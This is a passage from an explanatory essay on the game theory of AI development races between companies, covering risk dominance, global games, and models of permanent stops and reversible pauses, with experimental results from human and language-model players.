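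The evolutionary model in the same paper adds two conditional strategies that copy the rival's last choice but differ in their own first choice. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and reported its predictions for a population that responds strongly to payoffs. The table compares these predictions with the choices people made from the second round onward.

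| Maximum risk | Belief threshold for always being safe | Unsafe choices predicted by the evolutionary model | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None, since unsafe always pays more | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 3% | 2% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60%, the belief threshold is almost the same as in the running example. At 90%, safety is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is even slightly likely to be safe throughout. But people behaved almost identically in these two treatments. Each had more than 100 people, so a change close to the predicted fall from 98% to 2% would have been easy to detect. People in both treatments were unsafe somewhat less often than at 10%, so the risk had some effect, but there is no sign of a switch where risk dominance changes.

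The two-strategy calculation leaves out strategies that people actually use, such as being unsafe only in the first round. A player who does this against a rival who is always safe finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race at 90% maximum risk, that single unsafe choice carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99, so always being safe is not an equilibrium once such strategies are available. The evolutionary model includes these strategies and still predicts a sharp drop in unsafe play, because conditional safety becomes the only equilibrium at 90% maximum risk.

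The model fits the data best with much weaker selection (β = 0.01) and a 5% rate of random experimentation. With selection that weak, a player would copy someone who earned 10 points more only 52% of the time, barely above chance. The fit therefore gives little support to the claim that selection by payoffs produced the behaviour. Each person also took part in only one race, so nobody could see how others had done in earlier races and copy them.

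Events within the race were better predictors of unsafe choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to make unsafe choices later. Players were more likely to choose unsafely when behind and less likely when ahead, at least after rounds in which both had been safe. Willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict unsafe choices. These patterns fit the history dependence described in the previous section, but they need confirmation because the researchers looked for them only after their planned comparisons had found no effect. The bonuses were also small, and the setback hurt only the winner.

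### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game and compared them with the human players, using 60 records of play for each model. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The payoffs and rules were the same for all players, so the differences come from the players themselves. This suggests that in a one-time race, knowing who is racing can matter more than knowing which equilibrium is risk-dominant.

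OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human average, but it did not respond to events as people did. In a statistical model of the choices, the rival's last action was the most important predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5.4-nano had no single strong predictor. The most important predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

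It is also uncertain how well language models understand the game, and their choices are evidence about strategy only if they can follow it. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Adding a card that stated the immediate consequences of each choice raised its unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the game had not changed. Larger models may well keep track of the race better, but the researchers did not run this full test on the seven models in the main comparison.

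Two of the OpenAI models also played 180 races with three to five players. In the theory of Han and colleagues, larger races favour unsafe development over a wider range of risks, but the models' unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. The effect of a player's position in the race depended on the prompt. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, the model was unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

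## What can select an outcome when there is no long run

An AI race that happens only once is too short for rare errors to determine the outcome, so the 1993 evolutionary theorems can't show that it will end in racing. Risk dominance could still matter, because Harsanyi and Selten designed the criterion for rational players who meet once and don't know what to expect of each other. The evolutionary theorems are only one reason to expect play to conform to it. Another argument, also from 1993, reaches the same conclusion for a single play without assuming a population or mistakes.

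### Slightly different estimates of the danger

That argument comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. Players discard any action that can't be a best reply, and keep doing so given what the other player must have discarded. With two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant action survives as the observation error shrinks toward zero.

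One change to the running example shows how this works. Suppose that racing lowers the racer's payoff by an extra amount *h*, whatever the other company does, perhaps because the racer's own models endanger it. A company's payoffs are then as follows.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 − *h* | 2 − *h* |

A company earns 1 + *h* more from restraint than from racing if the other company restrains itself, and *h* − 2 more if the other races. If *h* is above 2, a company should restrain itself whatever the other does. If *h* is below −1, which means that racing brings a large extra benefit, it should race whatever the other does. Between these values, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The original example has *h* = 0.

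Neither company knows *h*. Each has only its own estimate, whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Morris and Shin (2000) use the same steps to analyze an investment game in *Global Games*.

A company with an estimate above 2 restrains. A company with an estimate just below 2 knows there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 2, in which case the rival will restrain. This makes restraint the better choice for any estimate above 1.79, even if the rival would race at every estimate below 2. Both companies can work this out, so each now expects a rival with an estimate of 1.8 to restrain. That lowers the threshold to 1.63, and the next step lowers it to 1.49. The same reasoning applies to racing. A company with an estimate below −1 races, which makes racing the better choice below −0.79, then below −0.63, and so on.

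The two limits meet at a single cut-off. A company whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects the rival to restrain with probability one half. It is indifferent between the two actions if

½(1 + *h*) + ½(*h* − 2) = 0,

which gives *h* = ½. Risk dominance simply assumes this even chance, whereas here it follows from being at the cut-off.

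If *h* is really zero, both companies will almost certainly have estimates below ½, so both will race and earn 2 when they could have earned 4. Better measurement doesn't help them, because the cut-off stays at ½ however small the errors become.

The argument works only if both ends of the range are possible. In Abraham and colleagues' model from the first section, a country whose rival races always gains by racing too, however large the danger *K*. No estimate of *K* makes restraint safe, so the reasoning can start only from the racing end. Private uncertainty therefore rules out restraint when *K* is below 2*G*, where racing is risk dominant, but leaves both outcomes possible when *K* is above 2*G*. Whether this model fits AI depends on whether a company makes itself safer by holding back alone. It does if its own models are the main threat to it, but not if a rival's model would be just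 as dangerous to everyone.

### How many others will restrain

With more than two players, a company at the cut-off doesn't know how its estimate ranks among the others. If there are five companies, its estimate is equally likely to have any rank. The companies with higher estimates will restrain, so the number of others restraining is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The cut-off is the estimate at which a company with this belief is indifferent between restraining and not restraining.

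Morris and Shin point out that a player can reach the right decision without the step-by-step reasoning. It can estimate the payoffs, assume that any share of the other players is equally likely to join in, and choose the best action given that assumption. The assumption is wrong away from the cut-off, but it still leads to the correct action.

If payoffs depend on the average behaviour of the others, as in the original running example, the number of companies makes no difference. Half of the others restrain on average under the uniform belief, so restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, as with two players. The number matters a great deal in the weakest-link game, where restraint pays only if everyone restrains. With *h* at zero, each company gives a 1/*N* chance to all the others restraining, so it expects *a*/*N* from restraint and 3/*N* + 2(*N* − 1)/*N* from racing. Restraint is therefore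 selected only if

*a* > 2*N* + 1.

The reward for mutual restraint must exceed 5 with two companies, 7 with three, 9 with four and 11 with five, so the running example's reward of 4 is too small in every case. If each company treated its rivals as independent coin flips, the threshold with five companies would rise from 11 to 33, because all four rivals would restrain only one time in 16. The threshold is lower under the uniform belief because all the companies are estimating the same danger, so they tend to be cautious together.

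This is also the condition under which Blume's logit errors lead to more time in restraint than in racing. Uniform errors select racing in the weakest-link game with three or more companies, whatever the payoffs. The informational argument therefore supports the evolutionary prediction based on logit errors over the one based on uniform errors.

Experiments give it some support too. *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Carlsson and Ganslandt, 1998) derives unique outcomes by adding noise to games like the one in which van Huyck and colleagues' students chose effort levels, and reports that these outcomes agree with the experiments. The uniform belief suggests why. A student who raises effort by one level gains 10 cents if everyone else has done the same and loses 10 cents otherwise. In a group of 15, the uniform belief gives the gain a probability of only 1/15, so effort should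 fall to the lowest level, as it did. In a pair, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so the calculation favours no effort level and doesn't explain why most fixed pairs reached the highest.

The prediction becomes less secure when players have more actions to choose from. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the global games approach to any number of players and actions, for games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. A single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one may depend on fine details of the noise. If AI companies can choose among several speeds, an analyst might need to know how the companies' estimation errors are distributed as well as their payoffs.

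### Why the evolutionary and informational arguments agree

*Interaction Games* (Morris, 1997) shows that games of incomplete information and games between neighbours have the same mathematical structure. Its leading example has the same payoffs as the running example. In both, a player who joins in gains 1 if the other player also joins in and loses 2 otherwise.

Suppose company A draws a number from 0 to 99. If it draws 0, it races whatever happens; otherwise it has the payoffs of the running example. Company B sees either A's number or the number just below it, with equal probability. If A draws 0, B sees 0 or 99, again with equal probability. When B sees 0, A's number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so B thinks A is at least 50% likely to race. B needs to be two-thirds confident that A will hold back before it does the same, so it races. When A draws 1, B is equally likely to have seen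 0 or 1, so A also thinks B is at least 50% likely to race, and A races too. The same reasoning applies to each higher number, so a 1% chance that A is set on racing is enough to make both companies race in every case.

Racing spreads around Ellison's circle in the same way. If the circle has 200 companies and one of them always races, each company corresponds to one number that A or B might see, and each step in one chain matches a step in the other. For each step on the circle, a company must get a chance to revise its choice, but the game of information requires only a step of reasoning, so A and B can work through the whole chain before either acts.

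The two results therefore agree because they share a common structure, so they are not independent confirmations of risk dominance. A feature of real races that breaks the chain in one setting may well break it in the other. Morris notes that games in which players must anticipate how their moves will affect what others do later don't fit this structure naturally. A few companies that watch one another are probably playing such a game.

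### What the companies know in common

The result also depends on how much of the companies' information is private. Suppose they share a public estimate of *h*, for example from a government testing institute, with standard deviation τ, while their private estimates have standard deviation σ. Rewritten for the running example, Morris and Shin's condition for a single equilibrium is

(9σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

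If σ is 0.1, τ must be at least about 0.3 to ensure a single equilibrium. When the public estimate is more accurate than this, there are again two equilibria for some values of the estimate. Each company can then predict fairly well what the other believes, so an expectation of either restraint or racing can sustain itself.

Public information has a large effect even when only one equilibrium exists. Suppose that τ is 0.5 and the public estimate of *h* is zero. A company that combines this with its private estimate will restrain itself only if the combined figure is above 0.76, instead of 0.5. The low public estimate reduces the company's own estimate of the danger, and the company also knows that its rival has seen the same figure. A public estimate of 1 lowers the cut-off to 0.24. An official finding that frontier models are dangerous could therefore change behaviour more than the same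 finding passed privately to each company.

Visible moves by rivals are another source of public information. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this among the criticisms of the global games approach, because information that players' actions produce, such as market prices, can restore multiple equilibria. In an AI race, releases and test scores could have this effect.

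Companies could also tell one another what they know about the danger. But a company that intends to race has the same reason to exaggerate *h* as it has to promise restraint. Morris and Shin show that fully honest reports are not an equilibrium when players have this incentive, although messages may still convey some information. Outside evaluators could replace the reports with measurements that everyone trusts. That would make the information more public, so racing might no longer be the only possible outcome, but restraint would not be guaranteed.

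In the experimental race in the previous section, people behaved almost identically on either side of the risk-dominance limit. This counts against using risk dominance alone to predict a single race. The experiment is a weaker test of global games, because both players knew the payoffs exactly and saw each other's choices.

### Stopping for good

When moves are visible and irreversible, one player can lead the others to the better equilibrium. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic Coordination Games*, studied how long *N* players delay when all gain from coordinating. If the time between moves is short enough, every equilibrium comes close to the efficient outcome.

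Suppose five racing companies play the weakest-link game with the original payoffs, but restraint is now permanent and visible. If four have committed themselves, the fifth earns 4 by joining them and 3 by racing, so it joins. The fourth can foresee this, so it joins once three have committed, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. If one company joins per period, the first to commit earns 0 instead of 2 for four periods and then 4 instead of 2. It earns more in total than it would under permanent racing if more than eight periods remain, and if the periods are days, the early loss is small. This calculation does not depend on risk dominance. But every company would prefer someone else to go first. For a fixed period length, Gale finds equilibria in which the delay grows in proportion to the number of players.

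Combining irreversible moves with private information brings back some of the uncertainty about the outcome. In *Equilibria in a Dynamic Global Game* (Heidhues and Melissas, 2003), players can wait for better information before making an investment they can't undo. The game has a single outcome if their payoffs fit together over time in a particular way, but otherwise it may have several.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a dangerous technology. Two firms develop it at the same constant speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

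A firm deciding whether to go further compares how fast progress would raise its profits with how likely disaster is. At some point the disaster rate catches up with the profit growth a firm could expect from moving ahead of a rival that is level with it and stays there. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will want to stop too. The race goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology. The argument for the upper limit extends to more than two firms.

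### Slow news and weak trust

Firms may learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. In one numerical case, own progress raises profits at a rate of 0.5, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, disaster strikes at a rate of 1 and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, an all-out race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within the first year. The values of the main options, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, are

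- 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1.18 if both race forever,
- 0.74 if one stops and the other never does, and
- 4.68 if one stops and the other follows as soon as it finds out, after a year on average.

Stopping first is therefore better than racing forever, even if news is delayed by a year. In this case, that holds up to an average delay of 15 years, or seven years if the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1. With a longer delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, alongside one in which both firms stop. When news is fast enough, every equilibrium ends the race. The firms may still go past the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

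Trust, the chance that a rival is willing to stop under the right conditions, also matters. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does, as a developer convinced that the danger is imaginary might be. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three zones.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Equilibrium outcomes |
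|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race forever |
| 9% to 17% | Either both race forever, or willing firms stop at once |
| Above 17% | Willing firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit |

The maximum probability that two willing firms race forever falls quickly as they trust each other more. It is about 4% if each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be willing.

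Faster news doesn't always help. If trust is only 8% and news takes three years on average to arrive, willing firms can still agree to stop at once. If it takes one year, they race forever in every equilibrium, because each would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the other firm seems too likely to hold out, but the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is still about 97%.

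These results depend on stops being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer applies if firms can resume development, because the threat to resume can keep a race going beyond it. The same threat could also support an earlier stop. The results also change if the technology remains dangerous after development stops. By stopping, a firm then avoids only the risk that further development would add, so a high but constant risk would give it no reason to stop.

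### Pauses that can end

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume at any time. In both models, firms know the risk, but here it depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, which rises at speed *g*. A firm can develop at any speed up to 1. When firms pace, they advance together at speed *g*, so their capabilities never exceed the level of safety.

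Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make an all-out race worth as much as it is under the actual risk. Lasting joint pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α.

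The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below it, both firms do better in a race. The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The limits differ by (1 − *g*)β, so the range with two equilibria is wider when rivals do more harm to each other's profits.

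In one numerical case, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is ½ and the discount rate is 3. The limits are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 times its initial profit flow if both firms race, but 0.3396 times if it slows to a safe pace until its rival catches up and the rival then races on. So if its rival will always race, the firm prefers to race too. But two firms that start level get 0.40 each if both keep to the safe pace, compared with 0.3448 if they race. The threat of a permanent race after any breach can keep them both at the safe pace.

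Hidden progress weakens that threat. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms whose new capabilities stay internal for a fixed time before they become visible and start to affect profits and risk. A firm can use this time to build a lead before its rival responds. With the same values and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 55% of the average time to disaster in an all-out race. If the disaster rate is 0.6, the lag must be below about 5% of that time. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, under the weaker definition of equilibrium used in this part of the model.

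This result supports using outside evaluators who can see unreleased models, like those who have begun work at Anthropic, because they reveal breaches sooner. The case for them is less clear when trust is low and stopping is permanent, since quicker confirmation can then tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

### Which assumptions fit an AI race

The approaches differ in what they make decisive.

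| Approach | What decides the outcome | When two outcomes remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 theorems | How many errors it takes to leave each equilibrium | Only when the counts tie |
| Global games | Payoffs and the belief at the cut-off | When public information is accurate enough |
| Permanent stops | How fast news travels and how far firms trust each other | When news is slow or trust is intermediate |
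| Reversible pauses | The level of risk and how long progress stays hidden | When risk is between the two limits |

Global games best capture companies' disagreement about the danger, which both of Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out. But in a basic global game, players choose once and at the same time, while AI companies can respond to each other's releases over several years. Permanent stops don't describe well what companies have proposed so far. The wait Amodei proposed fits the model of reversible pauses better, because a company observing it can resume at any time. That model also allows for hidden internal progress, which occurs in the industry. But it has only two firms and doesn't include a rival that will never slow down.

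When the models have two equilibria, a company's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the numerical case with reversible pauses, suppose the leader is unsure whether its rival will pace or race on after catching up. If the leader slows down, it gets 0.3699 if the rival paces, and 0.3396 if the rival races on and the leader starts racing again. Racing from the outset is worth 0.3448, so slowing down is the better choice if the rival is at least 17% likely to pace, compared with two thirds in the running example. The threshold is much lower here because the leader can see what its rival does and resume racing, so misplaced trust lowers its payoff by only about 1.5% relative to racing from the outset.
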